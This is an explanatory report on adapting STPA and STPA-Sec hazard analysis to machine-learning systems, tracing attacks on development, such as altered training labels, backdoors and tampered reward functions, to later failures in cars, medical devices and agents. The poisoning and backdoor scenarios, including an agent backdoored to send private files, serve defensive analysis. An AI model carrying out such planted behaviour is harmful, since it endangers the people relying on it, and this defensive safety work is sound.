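# Tracing Attacks on AI Development to Later Losses in Operation with STPA

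## What is STPA, and what changes when the harm comes months after the attack?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out, before anything has gone wrong, how a system could harm people or fail at its task. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from systems theory, and engineers use it in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and defence. Some now apply it to systems that contain machine learning, and to deliberate attacks on those systems.

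An attack on AI development can precede the harm by months. Suppose that in March someone misuses an account at a company that labels images for a carmaker and changes some of the labels. The carmaker trains a model on the images, tests it and installs it in its cars. In September the automatic braking of one car fails and the car hits a pedestrian. By then the labelling company may have closed the account and deleted the images. To prevent such a case, an analyst has to connect the label changes at one company with a command that a car's computer failed to give months later. STPA provides much of what the analyst needs, but the main diagram in a usual analysis doesn't show this connection.

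### The four steps

Older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, look for parts that can fail and for combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in their STPA handbook that many accidents in software-heavy systems happen without any part failing, because components that each work as specified interact badly. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. A person, computer or organisation has to keep the rest of the system within limits, and the analyst looks for ways in which that control could be inadequate.

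The handbook's main example is an airliner's autobrake. Pilots arm it before landing, and it applies the wheel brakes by itself after touchdown.

The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders will not accept, such as death or injury, a damaged aircraft, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For example, it is a hazard if an aircraft slows down too little after landing, even though this may hurt nobody on a long, empty runway. The designers define the hazard in terms of the aircraft because they can control the aircraft but cannot count on an empty runway. Leveson and Thomas also warn against writing "brake failure" at this stage. Brake failure is a possible cause of the hazard, and an analyst who starts from one cause tends to overlook others.

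Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram with controllers at the top and the processes they control below. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, which STPA calls control actions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. In the example, the flight crew sits above a brake control unit, which sits above the wheel brakes. Each controller has a control algorithm, the rule by which it chooses commands, and a process model, its beliefs about the state of what it controls. In software, these beliefs are stored values. The brake unit stores whether the aircraft is on the ground and updates that value using the wheel speed and switches that react to weight on the wheels. The diagram shows what each controller can command. It does not show physical wiring or imply that commands are carried out.

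With the diagram in hand, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. The result is a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs). A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Autobrake example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the autobrake |
| The controller gives it | A brake command during a normal takeoff |
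| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | A brake command that comes too many seconds after touchdown |
| The controller keeps it up too long or stops it too soon | Braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Commands given in the wrong amount, such as too little braking on landing or more braking on one side than the other, belong in the second row. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. The claim covers the forms a bad command can take, but no table guarantees that the analyst has thought of every circumstance that could make a command bad.

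An unsafe control action (UCA) must specify the context that makes the action unsafe. Braking is needed on landing but can be dangerous late in a takeoff, so an analyst can't judge whether "the autobrake brakes" is unsafe without knowing when it happens. The handbook requires the context to describe actual conditions. If the computer brakes during takeoff because it has wrongly registered a landing, the context is "during takeoff", and the analyst records the computer's error as a cause in the next step. The analyst also turns each UCA into a requirement, in this case that the autobrake must not give a brake command during a normal takeoff.

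In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each UCA to loss scenarios, which describe what could cause it. For example, the brake command on landing can be missing even when no part has broken. While the anti-skid function is working, the wheel-speed reading can drop to zero for a moment, so the controller treats the aircraft as stopped and gives no brake command while the aircraft is still rolling fast. Other scenarios for the same UCA involve a flaw in the control algorithm, an unsafe command from a higher-level controller, or a breakdown such as a dead controller or failed sensor. The analyst also has to consider safe commands that never take effect, as when a wiring error keeps the brake command from reaching the brakes.

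Throughout the analysis, the analyst labels each item with what it leads to, so a UCA is listed with the number of its hazard and a hazard with the numbers of its losses. These trace links let a reviewer follow an obscure sensor fault to the death or damage it could cause, or work back from the loss to the fault.

### Adding an attacker

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec. They criticized ordinary security work for treating the threat as the cause of the loss. They argued that a threat only exploits a vulnerable state, so analysts should examine the structure that allowed the system to enter that state.

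According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst draws the control structure and finds the UCAs in the same way for security as for safety. The extra work for security is in the loss scenarios. If a scenario contains a flawed control algorithm, the analyst asks whether and how an adversary could have introduced the flaw. If it contains wrong feedback or a lost command, the analyst asks whether an adversary could have injected, faked, altered, intercepted or read the signal. For the autobrake, this adds a scenario in which an attacker feeds the controller a false wheel speed of zero.

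That attacker causes the same missing brake command as the anti-skid function did, because in both cases the controller accepts a single reading of zero as proof that the aircraft has stopped. Making the controller compare that reading with an independent measure of the aircraft's motion addresses the accident. It also makes the attack harder, because the attacker must now falsify both sources so that they agree. The designer can make this change without knowing who would attack or why. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that "Accidents and attacks arise from same design flaws". They name malicious intent as the primary difference and expect that removing the flaw may prevent both.

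Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, object that STPA-Sec does not separate intentional causes from other causes, even though security analysis is about intentional ones. They propose adding a profile of the attacker's skills and motives, along with attack-defence trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps and match countermeasures to them. Their example is an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which the attackers used a phishing email to get into the plant's network, moved on to the production network and left the operators unable to stop a blast furnace. An analyst who lists possible faults one at a time would have difficulty finding that sequence.

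The two positions are partly compatible. The shared-flaw argument is a good guide to what a designer should repair. It is little help in judging how hard to look for flaws or how likely the bad combination is, because an accident finds a weak spot by chance and an attacker searches for it. This difference is larger in machine learning. A tired labeller scatters mistakes over thousands of images, where they may do little damage, while someone who means harm can put the same number of mistakes on one kind of image.

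### How a model gets into a system

A machine-learning model for a car or aircraft goes through a sequence of stages, usually called a pipeline. People collect data and label it, for instance by marking pedestrians in photographs. A training program then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs closely match the labels. Evaluators test the model on data not used in training, and if they are satisfied, somebody approves the release. In operation, the model receives new inputs, and its outputs are either commands or information for the controller that gives commands. Developers later retrain the model, often on data gathered in operation, and the sequence starts again. Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a particular mark in an image.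 Poisoning can plant a backdoor, but some poisoning only makes a model worse overall. An attacker with access to the finished model can also plant a backdoor directly.

A model can occupy two places in a control structure. If it chooses the commands, it is part of the control algorithm. If it recognises objects and reports them to other software, it supplies feedback, and a mistake there gives the controller a false process model. Either way, the car in September shows only the final symptom. A missed pedestrian looks much the same whether the cause was a poisoned label, a shortage of night-time photographs or a dirty lens. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 survey that also proposes an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA, argues that the root causes of a machine learning failure can lie in the model's architecture, training or data collection, and that observing failures in operation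 is not enough to find them. It therefore draws the stages of development as control loops too, which most analyses do not do.

### What the usual diagram leaves out

STPA's definitions don't limit how much time may pass between a command and the loss it leads to. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that will lead to a hazard in a certain context and a worst-case environment, and a hazard will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Analysts of ordinary accidents already deal with old mistakes all the time.

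*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a teaching example. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal that meant "touchdown". The computer switched off the descent engines, as its specification required after landing, and the lander fell to the surface and broke up. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers knew that the legs would produce false signals when they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that point. Its programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The decisive omission was therefore made during development on Earth but had no effect until the legs opened above Mars, and STPA can readily describe it.

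The altered labels are a harder case than the lander's omission, which was a property of the design that a reviewer could have found by reading the requirements. Someone at another company changed the labels, and the effect is now spread over a model's parameters, where nobody can simply read it off. STPA-Sec does prompt the analyst to ask whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into the control algorithm, and the analyst can answer "yes, by changing labels". But that answer is one line at the end of a loss scenario. To prevent the attack, the analyst has to ask all of STPA's questions about March as well as September: who could change a label, who accepted the change, and what feedback would have revealed it. To ask them, the analyst needs a diagram that includes the labeller and the dataset.

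Walsh and colleagues analyzed a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises with the help of AI. As is usual, their control structure diagram shows parts that all run at the same time, in this case during a patrol: the human operator, an AI agent, a server that gives the agent its tools, a flight control system, a computer vision model and the drones with their sensors. The presentation lists poisoned training data among the attacks that distinguish AI from older software. Yet when one team of analysts played the attacker and devised 21 attacks, none of the 20 that Walsh and colleagues list by title is described as tampering with training data. The nearest uses false alarms to corrupt a language model's memory while the model is in use. The defenders' diagram does not fully explain this omission, because the attacking team had limited knowledge of the system and drew its own sketch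 of it. But that sketch also showed only a drone in flight and no earlier stage.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Control Structures in STAMP to Manage Safety-Critical Industrial Establishments* (Simone, Nakhal Akel et al., 2025) identifies the same limit outside machine learning. It models the European rules for plants that handle dangerous substances, and finds that a control structure represents interactions "statically". An authority cannot approve a plant's safety report before examining it, and the operator has to update the report at least every five years, but the arrows in the diagram show neither fact. The paper adds a table that records what each command or piece of feedback depends on, how often it must recur and how long it remains valid. It does not consider attackers and works through only one process from the rules, so the table is a suggestion rather than a tested remedy. Leveson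 (2003), who originated the method, already recognised the limit and used one kind of model for a system's static structure and another, system dynamics, to simulate the effects of change over time.

A static control structure does not fit the car case, because each box in it stands for a controller that can give commands and receive feedback. By September, the person behind the labelling account does neither, nor does an honest developer who trained the model and has since left the company. The driver and the carmaker learn of the crash, but they cannot go back and withdraw a label, so the feedback never leads to a correction.

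If the labelling company has replaced the dataset with a corrected version, an analyst who inspects the current data will find nothing wrong, even though the cars still run a model trained on the old version. A diagram with a single "training data" box cannot represent this because it does not show which data went into which model.

If the attacker planted a backdoor, every control loop in the car may work as it should until the trigger appears, with the software registering the road correctly and braking when it should. The third row of the UCA table, "too early" or "too late", covers commands that arrive at the wrong moment for the process they act on, such as braking that starts seconds after touchdown. It has no place for a delay of six months, since a false label that arrives in March, in time for training, is not late in this sense. The analyst also needs a way to record that a fault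 is present but inactive, and what would trigger it.

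## How can development and operation be drawn as connected control structures?

A diagram that includes the labeller and the dataset has a precedent outside machine learning. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) models a regulated industry such as air transport as two hierarchies of controllers side by side, one that develops the system and one that operates it. Both have legislators at the top, followed by regulators, insurers and courts, and then company management. On the development side, project managers give safety standards and constraints to designers and builders, who send back hazard analyses, test reports and progress reports. On the operating side, managers give work instructions to the people and computers that run the physical process, and receive problem reports, audits and requests for changes.

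Leveson draws both development and operation because an aircraft manufacturer may control only development, while safety in flight depends on both the design and how the airline uses the aircraft. The manufacturer therefore has to tell airlines how to operate the aircraft safely and what conditions of use it assumed in its safety analysis. The airlines report on how the aircraft performs over its lifetime. Developers should also give the system's maintainers their hazard analyses and the reasons for safety-related design choices. The constraints that guided the design should become the basis for operating procedures and audits.

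The car case involves similar exchanges:

| Direction | Leveson's general model | The car with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Development to operation | Operating assumptions and procedures; later, revised procedures, new software and replacement hardware | The trained model, the conditions in which it was tested, and later updates |
| Operation to development | Problem reports, incidents, change requests, performance audits | Crash reports, complaints, and images that the cars record for further training |

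The recorded images are the main new element. People read a problem report before they change a design, but images can go straight into the next training set. The analyst also has to add controllers, since Leveson expects each industry to adapt the general model. Here the labelling company is a supplier with its own managers, staff and rules for accounts. The carmaker controls it indirectly, through a contract and whatever checks it makes on the delivered labels.

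### Most analyses start after release

Few STPA analyses of machine learning have modelled both development and operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* screened 144 papers that combined STPA with machine learning, robotics or autonomous systems, and kept 31. Of these, 29 modelled only the system in operation. The other two, a 2018 paper by Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui and a 2020 paper by Kaneko, Yoshioka and Sasaki, both concern autonomous vehicles and cover security as well as safety. They are among only five of the 31 papers that cover security at all. These numbers are too small to prove much, but someone looking for places where an attacker could get in has an obvious reason to look at development.

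The survey ends in 2023, and newer work has often covered only operation. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. In its opening example, a glucose meter sends readings to a phone, which passes them to a cloud model that predicts how much insulin the patient needs. The tool treats every connected component as a place where an attacker could feed false data to the model while it is in use. It searches a public database of software vulnerabilities and uses a language model to write out the steps of possible attacks.

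This focus makes sense because patients and clinics often connect meters and phones of various brands themselves after the manufacturer has finished its design, so the manufacturer has trouble foreseeing the weak points. But the tool takes the trained model as given. If someone had altered the training records, the dose could be wrong even if every glucose reading were genuine.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list ways people could lose control of an AI system. They sketch how one AI system belongs to different control systems in different phases of its life, and their table of causes has a column for the phase. However, they analyze only operation and leave out malevolent people inside or outside the system. An analyst could extend the table to cover an attack on development, but would have to add the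 development control loops and the attacker.

Parada's (2023) MIT thesis, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*, is closer in subject. It applies STPA-Sec to models that learn from labelled examples. Parada argues for a system-wide view because such a model can have millions or billions of parameters, which makes its decisions hard to explain by examining its internals. The thesis offers general recommendations for this class of systems, so an analyst still has to work out who controls what in a particular company.

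### One diagram for the whole lifecycle

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* proposes an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA, which puts development and operation in one diagram. The horizontal axis follows the lifecycle from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. The vertical axis adds detail, from a whole component down to the layers of a neural network, the successive calculations that turn an input into an output. The ordinary control structure of the system in use fills one region of the diagram, and DeepSTPA adds control loops around it.

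Its worked example is an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated environment and receives a score for the results. A formula called the reward function sets the scores and so determines what the program is trained to achieve. The developers don't collect labelled images, so the data preparation stage becomes "environment preparation".

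The analysis starts with three losses: damage to the vehicle, damage to things around it, and injury to people. The diagram that follows shows a developer designing the reward function and the simulated traffic situations during environment preparation. Both pass to the training stage, where developers choose the network's structure, decide how often it should try new actions instead of familiar ones, and set up the store of past trials from which it learns. Developers then test the trained model in simulation or in real surroundings and install it in the vehicle, where it receives sensor data and sends signals to the brakes.

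The UCAs occur in both development and operation. In operation, the braking component does not provide the correct signal, which an analyst would also find with an ordinary STPA. In development, a developer designs an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal, or chooses a wrong setting for training. To trace the wrong braking signal to the reward function, the analyst follows the arrows backwards from the component in the vehicle to the model that passed evaluation, then to the training stage, and then to the reward function that the developer wrote. The car case needs this kind of connection between a signal in September and a decision in March.

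On the vertical axis, DeepSTPA breaks the wrong signal down into faults inside the network. For example, a layer may extract too little information because it scans its input through too large a window or moves the window in steps that are too large. DeepSTPA lists this fault as another UCA, which uses the term loosely, because no controller in the vehicle gives such a command. A developer chose the window size before training, so the fault belongs on the lifecycle axis as a development decision, or in a loss scenario as a cause.

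The paper establishes that a route to the reward function exists, but doesn't explain why evaluation failed to catch that the function was incomplete. It works out loss scenarios only for a different fault, in which the network wrongly estimates the value of its best available action.

Both of DeepSTPA's development examples are also human errors. DeepSTPA has a category for "perturbed" control actions, which could include deliberate tampering, but neither example uses it. An attacker who deleted a secondary goal from the reward function would leave the same formula as a careless developer, and the arrows would lead back to it in either case. The analyst would then have to find out who else could edit the file, but the example's diagram shows only the developer acting on the reward function.

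Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, also use a single overall diagram. It covers a system that looks for risks in the weekly reports that managers at The Aerospace Corporation, where Crombie and Byrne work, write about their customers. One language model flags paragraphs with a negative tone as risks. Another model compares the reports, and a person reviews risks that score at least 65 percent for similarity between customers. The diagram runs from the chief engineer's office, which sponsored the system, through the tool's designers to the tuning, evaluation and use of the model.

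Crombie and Byrne find 13 control loops in this structure. In one, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news and checks how many negative items they send. In another, a developer sets an acceptable rate of false alarms and gets training results back. A missed risk could therefore start with a manager who leaves something out of a report, long before any model processes that report.

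Unlike DeepSTPA's example, Crombie and Byrne's analysis includes a planted fault. It lists backdoor malware in an open-source model as a hazard, to be countered with a security scan of the model and monitoring of the system. Under the STPA handbook's rules, a backdoor is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, just as "brake failure" would be. A backdoor could cause the system to overlook an important risk, which the presentation lists as a separate hazard. Listing both as hazards hides that one can cause the other.

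The Aerospace Corporation adapted an open-source model that others had built, so part of the development took place before its own developers began. A complete control structure would need to include those earlier developers too.

### Several diagrams with shared borders

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, draw nine small diagrams instead. They developed their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), from three cases. In the first, a hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening illness caused by infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. In the second, researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third case is text-to-image platforms, which some artists use to make storyboards for videos. Rismani and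 colleagues divided each case into three parts and drew a control structure for each part.

For the sepsis model, the diagrams cover data collection, model development and clinical use. In data collection, a team selects records from the hospital database and processes them into a training set. One hazard is a mislabelled dataset, and one UCA is that the team labels sepsis cases as healthy comparison cases, or the reverse. In model development, a data scientist selects a model, tunes it and simulates its use over time. In clinical use, the system raises alarms, and a physician orders blood tests and prescribes treatment. One hazard is that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late. Together, the diagrams cover the whole path from a wrong label to a baby being treated too late.

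Rismani and colleagues argue that dividing the system does not lose such paths, because the parts share control actions and feedback through which a hazard in one part can lead to losses in another. Their sepsis case only partly supports this. The dataset enters the model development diagram as an input, and the PHASE guideline does not count inputs as control actions because an input does not constrain whatever receives it. The guideline applies the four ways of being unsafe only to control actions, so the UCA table has no row for a dataset that is already corrupt when it passes from one diagram to the next.

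The hazard tables also have a gap. Each part of the sepsis case has its own list of hazards, numbered from H1, and each hazard is linked directly to the losses. The tables link the mislabelled dataset to loss of life, but not to the late diagnosis that would cause it. The analyst has to add that link so that a reviewer who starts from the late diagnosis can trace it back to the labels.

The insulin case is a better model for such a link. Rismani and colleagues list an improperly designed reward function among the causes of a wrong dose from the device in use. Their diagram for designing the model includes specifying the reward function among the developer's actions that can be unsafe. The analyst can record that the cause in one diagram and the action in the other are the same event. DeepSTPA makes the same connection within a single diagram, tracing a wrong output in use to an incomplete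 reward function.

The storyboard case shows that controllers in development need not be people. One team sets requirements for the training data, another designs filters and chooses their thresholds, and an automatic filter then removes images and captions. A filter that is too strict can make the dataset less diverse, and one that is too lax lets harmful material through. An attacker who could change a threshold would alter the dataset without editing any images. PHASE has no separate category for such deliberate tampering with development. It sorts the UCAs from its cases into malfunctions, poor decisions or misuse, and failures of communication.

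### One large diagram or several linked ones

If everything is in one diagram, a reader can follow the path without matching items across several documents, but the diagram would be large. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 19 stages in the life of a machine-learning model, from defining the problem to taking the model out of service. Some of these stages would need several controllers each.

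For its own analysis, that paper merges the 19 stages into five phases: data preparation, general training, fine-tuning for particular tasks, adjustment to human feedback, and deployment. None of the five is named for evaluation, security testing or packaging for release, though each of these has its own place among the 19 stages. Drawing one box per phase would be easy, but an analyst who did so could lose sight of the steps that determine whether a compromised model reaches its users.

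Drawing a single diagram also requires somebody who knows the whole system. A labelling company may not want to show a carmaker how it manages its staff accounts, and the carmaker may not want to share the design of its braking software. With separate diagrams, each company can analyze what it controls, and the companies need to agree only on what passes between them. PHASE draws the borders between diagrams where somebody has the authority to act, and advises analysts to begin each diagram with three or four controllers and processes, a size that is easy to check.

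Leveson also allows an analyst to study part of a large structure and treat the rest as its surroundings, provided the analyst identifies hazards for the whole system and works down from there. Meeting this condition would fix the sepsis tables. If the carmaker and the labelling company each write their own hazards, their lists will have little to do with each other. If both start from "the car comes too close to a pedestrian", each can ask how its own part of the system could contribute to that hazard.

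None of these works draws the same system both ways, so there is no direct test of which layout helps analysts find more. Linked diagrams seem better for an attack that crosses company borders, provided that they all use the same list of losses and system-level hazards. Anything that passes between diagrams also needs the same name in both. If "training set, version 4" is an output of the labelling diagram, it should be an input of the training diagram under that name. A small overview with one box for each part can then show the attack's full route.

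### The handoff

The most important border for a delayed attack is between development and operation. The handoff moves a model, with its documents and assumptions, across that border and changes the model's place in the control structure.

The insulin case shows most clearly how the model changes from a controlled process to a controller. In the diagram for designing the model, the developer controls the model by choosing its reward function, training environment, inputs and settings. In the diagram of the device in use, the model sets how much insulin the pump delivers and when, using feedback from a glucose monitor. The patient makes none of these decisions, and the developer does not appear in this diagram.

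The model is the controlled process in the development diagram and the controller in the operation diagram, and the analyst needs to record that the two are the same model. During development, an incomplete reward function is an unsafe action by the developer. After the handoff, its effects are part of the model's control algorithm. The recorded link lets the analyst trace a bad rule in the device back to the design decision that caused it, and trace that decision forward to its effect on a patient. An analyst who studied only one of the diagrams would miss this connection.

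Not every model becomes a controller. The car's model, which only reports pedestrians, is a controlled process in development and a source of feedback in operation. The sepsis model's role depends on the hospital. Its alarms are feedback if physicians are free to ignore the system, but if the hospital requires physicians to use it, Rismani and colleagues place the system above the physician and treat its alarms as control actions. A hospital could change this rule without altering the model, so the damage from a poisoned label would depend partly on a decision that the developers might never hear about.

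*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf, gives a reason to keep the handoff separate from training. It explains that deployment connects what a model has learned to real authority, in the form of tools, permissions and live sessions. An analyst who merges the two stages will find it hard to tell a bias from training apart from excessive authority granted at release. In an attack, a backdoor can make an agent send private files to a stranger only if somebody gave the agent access to those files. The people who guard the training data and the people who grant permissions can each prevent the loss, so the analysis should give each group its own requirement.

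Ordinary data can also change roles at the handoff. Leveson describes how a typing error on a tape caused the loss of a Titan/Centaur launcher and the Milstar satellite it was carrying. The flight computer used the tape to work out steering instructions for the engines. For the developers, the tape was something to prepare and check, but in flight its contents were in effect part of the control software's process model. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each developer thought someone else was doing it.

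The diagram therefore needs more than an arrow labelled "deploy model". It should show who approves the transfer, who can refuse it, and what the operator learns about the developers' assumptions. The analyst can also add a handoff constraint, a condition that whatever passes from development to operation must satisfy. For the car, the constraint might be that someone outside the labelling company has checked the labels used to develop the model. A handoff constraint makes up for the missing row in the UCA table because it applies to whatever is handed over, whether or not anyone counts it as a command.

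### Retraining turns the sequence into a loop

After the handoff, developers often retrain the model on data from operation, and some companies automate much of this work.

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes such a system for factories. For each product, the system trains a digital twin, a model that predicts how the production process will respond. It also trains a control policy, which recommends settings for the process, through simulated runs on the twin. The system first trains several versions of the twin and tests them on production runs kept out of training. If the test fails, it selects new data and tries once more. If that fails too, it uses a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects a process according to its measured error. Once a twin has passed, the system trains and tests several versions of the policy.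 It then sends the successful models to controllers in the factory, and their performance there triggers the next round.

An attacker could affect the policy without touching it by falsifying records of production runs. The false records could distort the twin, which could then lead the policy to learn harmful settings. The analyst would need a condition on what passes from the twin to the policy, as well as a handoff constraint on what reaches the factory.

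*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the maintenance of AI systems as a control loop. The controlled process consists of the deployed system, its models and the pipelines that produce them. Monitoring tools act as sensors. Evaluation checks and programs that detect changes in the data compare the readings with the current specification. Retraining, a return to an earlier version, or a call for human help then corrects the system. On this view, development continues after operation begins, because events in operation can trigger it. The analyst can treat "retrain" as a command like any other and ask when it would be unsafe. Retraining could be unsafe while the recent data contain false records, and so could delaying it after road conditions have changed.

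The loop also lets an attacker reach development through operation. The SAMD tool looks for ways to feed false readings to a model in use. If the model never changes, removing the source of the false readings protects later decisions. But if developers retrain it on the stored readings, the next version may still be damaged long after the attacker has gone. The connected diagram therefore needs an arrow from the sensors in use to the training set, alongside the problem reports in Leveson's model, and a controller that decides which readings may enter the training set.

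The diagram also needs version numbers, because each trip around the loop produces a new model while the old one may still be in use. Leveson warns that parts of a system can change at different rates, and gives the example of two US Army helicopters that US Air Force fighters shot down over northern Iraq in 1994. The fighter pilots were using new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. Similarly, if a carmaker corrects the labels and retrains the model but some owners wait months to install the update, both sound and poisoned versions will be on the road.

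Across their cases, Rismani and colleagues saw the related problem that retraining, updates and wider use can change what a model does faster than an organization revises its safeguards. Redrawing every diagram after each update would be slow and often unnecessary. If the controllers and their powers have stayed the same, the analyst can keep the diagrams and attach new version numbers to the dataset, the model and the assumptions that pass between them. After the crash in September, an investigator could then find the dataset used to train that car's model, even if the developers had trained three more models since.

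## How is an unsafe development action written down when its hazard lies in the future?

Once the development diagram includes the people who handle training data, the analyst can go through their commands and ask when each would be unsafe. Suppose the carmaker's data team approves batches of labelled images from the labelling company for training, and in March it approves the batch with the altered labels. This approval helps cause the crash in September, but at the time no car carries the model and nobody is in danger. The analyst has to record the approval in a format that engineers usually apply to commands such as "brake", which take effect within seconds.

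### The five parts of an unsafe control action

According to Leveson and Thomas, an unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to one or more hazards. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives a short example in which a car's computer shifts the car into park while it is moving. The data team's approval fits the same pattern, except that its last part is still open:

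| Part | Shifting into park | Approving the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The car's computer | The data team |
| Type | Provides | Provides |
| Control action | The shift-to-park command | Approval of a batch for training |
| Context | While the vehicle is moving | When pedestrians in the batch carry false labels and the carmaker plans to train the braking model on it |
| Link to hazard | H-1 | Depends on how the analyst bridges the months in between |

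### Writing a context before the danger exists

The context of the shift-to-park command is easy to write because the car is already moving, so the danger is present. When the data team approves the batch, there is no trained model yet, no car using it and nobody in front of that car. Writing the later outcome in place of the context, as in "the data team approves a batch that causes a crash", is a common mistake according to the STPA handbook, which gives the example of an autobrake that brakes "resulting in a collision". The data team can't tell from such an entry when to withhold approval, so the analyst can't turn it into a requirement.

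Leveson and Thomas let the context include environmental conditions, the state of the controlled process or the controller, earlier actions, and parameters of the command. All of these can be facts in March. Here the data team's controlled process is the batch, and its state includes false labels on pedestrians. The carmaker's plan for the batch also matters, because the same approval would harm nobody if the images were only for a classroom demonstration. The plan concerns the future, but it exists in March and somebody can look it up.

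A dataset's intended use can change after approval. If the data team approved the batch for a demonstration and a manager reassigned it to the braking model in May, the unsafe action would be the manager's. The analyst therefore needs to examine the command "change what this dataset is for" as well as "approve".

Some phrases that look like contexts for an unsafe control action (UCA) are causes, such as "when the team believes that the labels are correct". A context can include an earlier action, so "when an attacker has altered the labels" is permissible, but it makes the UCA too narrow because a careless contractor's false labels could endanger the same pedestrians. If the context mentions only that the labels are false, one UCA covers both cases, and the attacker is one of its possible causes.

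The analyst rewrites the UCA as the constraint "the data team must not approve a batch for the braking model when pedestrians in it carry false labels". The team can't detect false labels from a delivery note, so the analyst has to ask what feedback would reveal them, such as a second set of labels for a sample of the images.

The analyst can't drop the unsafe control action (UCA) just because a release test should catch a bad model. STPA is a worst-case analysis, and under the handbook, a UCA stays on the list even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work.

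### What "too early or too late" means

The approval belongs to the type "provides". The type "too early or too late" concerns when the controller gives the command, so the six months between the approval and the crash don't place it there. In a 2024 introduction to STPA, Thomas draws a safe command as a block on a timeline. A command may still be safe if it starts slightly early, but not if it starts much too early. The timeline shows when the command starts and stops, but not how long its effects take to appear.

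Khan (2019) gives the example of a fire sprinkler system whose controller starts the water too long after detecting smoke, so the system does not put out the fire in time. The command is unsafe because of the delay between the smoke and the command.

For the data team, an approval is too early if it comes before a reviewer has finished checking the labels, even if the harm follows a year later. Withdrawing a batch is too late if developers have already trained a model on it. Rismani and colleagues noticed in their own cases that what counted as too early or too late often depended more on the social setting than on technical timing. The data team's deadline usually depends on another person's decision rather than on a number of seconds, as it would for an autobrake.

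The remaining type, a command that lasts too long or stops too soon, doesn't apply to an approval given once. It would apply to a quarantine on suspect data, which the team could lift too soon. The six months belong in the explanation of how the approval leads to the hazard.

### Three ways to write the link

Suppose the carmaker's list includes the hazard H-1, "the car comes too close to a pedestrian". Suppose also that the analysis of the car in use contains the UCA "the braking software does not give the brake command while the car is closing in on a pedestrian [H-1]". The analyst can connect the approval to these entries in at least three ways. The division into A, B and C is new to this report.

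| Way | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| A. Direct link to the hazard | "The data team approves a batch for training when pedestrians in it carry false labels and the carmaker plans to train the braking model on it [H-1]" |
| B. Link through a handoff constraint | The same sentence, but ending in "[HC-1]". HC-1 is the constraint "in the training data of any model released to cars, false labels on pedestrians must stay below an agreed rate in every kind of scene [H-1]". In the analysis of the car, a loss scenario starts from a model that violates HC-1 |
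| C. Cause of an operational UCA | In the analysis of the car: "the braking software gives no brake command because the model does not report the pedestrian; the model learned from false labels in a batch that the data team approved". The analyst then enters the approval as a UCA in the development structure and looks for its causes there |

**Way A** satisfies the handbook's rules with the least effort. The UCA has all five parts, and H-1 describes the whole car. The drawback is that a reviewer can't check why the approval matters to pedestrians. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to add a comment when the connection between a UCA and a hazard is not obvious. Too little braking on a runway needs no comment. For the batch, the comment would have to cover the training, the release test, the installation and the model's failure to report a pedestrian. Somebody could have prevented the crash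 at each of these points.

DeepSTPA, the extension proposed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, comes closest to way A. It links "Incomplete reward function design" directly to the three losses its analysis starts from, skipping the hazard. The paper's list of the parts of a UCA also leaves out the hazard link. That entry has no controller or context either, although the paper requires both. With all five parts, it could read "the developer submits a reward function for training when it omits a goal that the braking model has to meet [H-1]".

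**Way B** gives those who analyze development and those who analyze operation a common point to work towards. It breaks the handbook's rules if the analyst lists a violation of HC-1 as a hazard, because a hazard has to describe the whole system. If the system is the car, false labels are a flaw in how one component was made, like a badly made brake pad. The analyst can avoid this problem by recording HC-1 as a constraint with its own link to H-1, so that the approval is still linked to a system-level hazard through HC-1.

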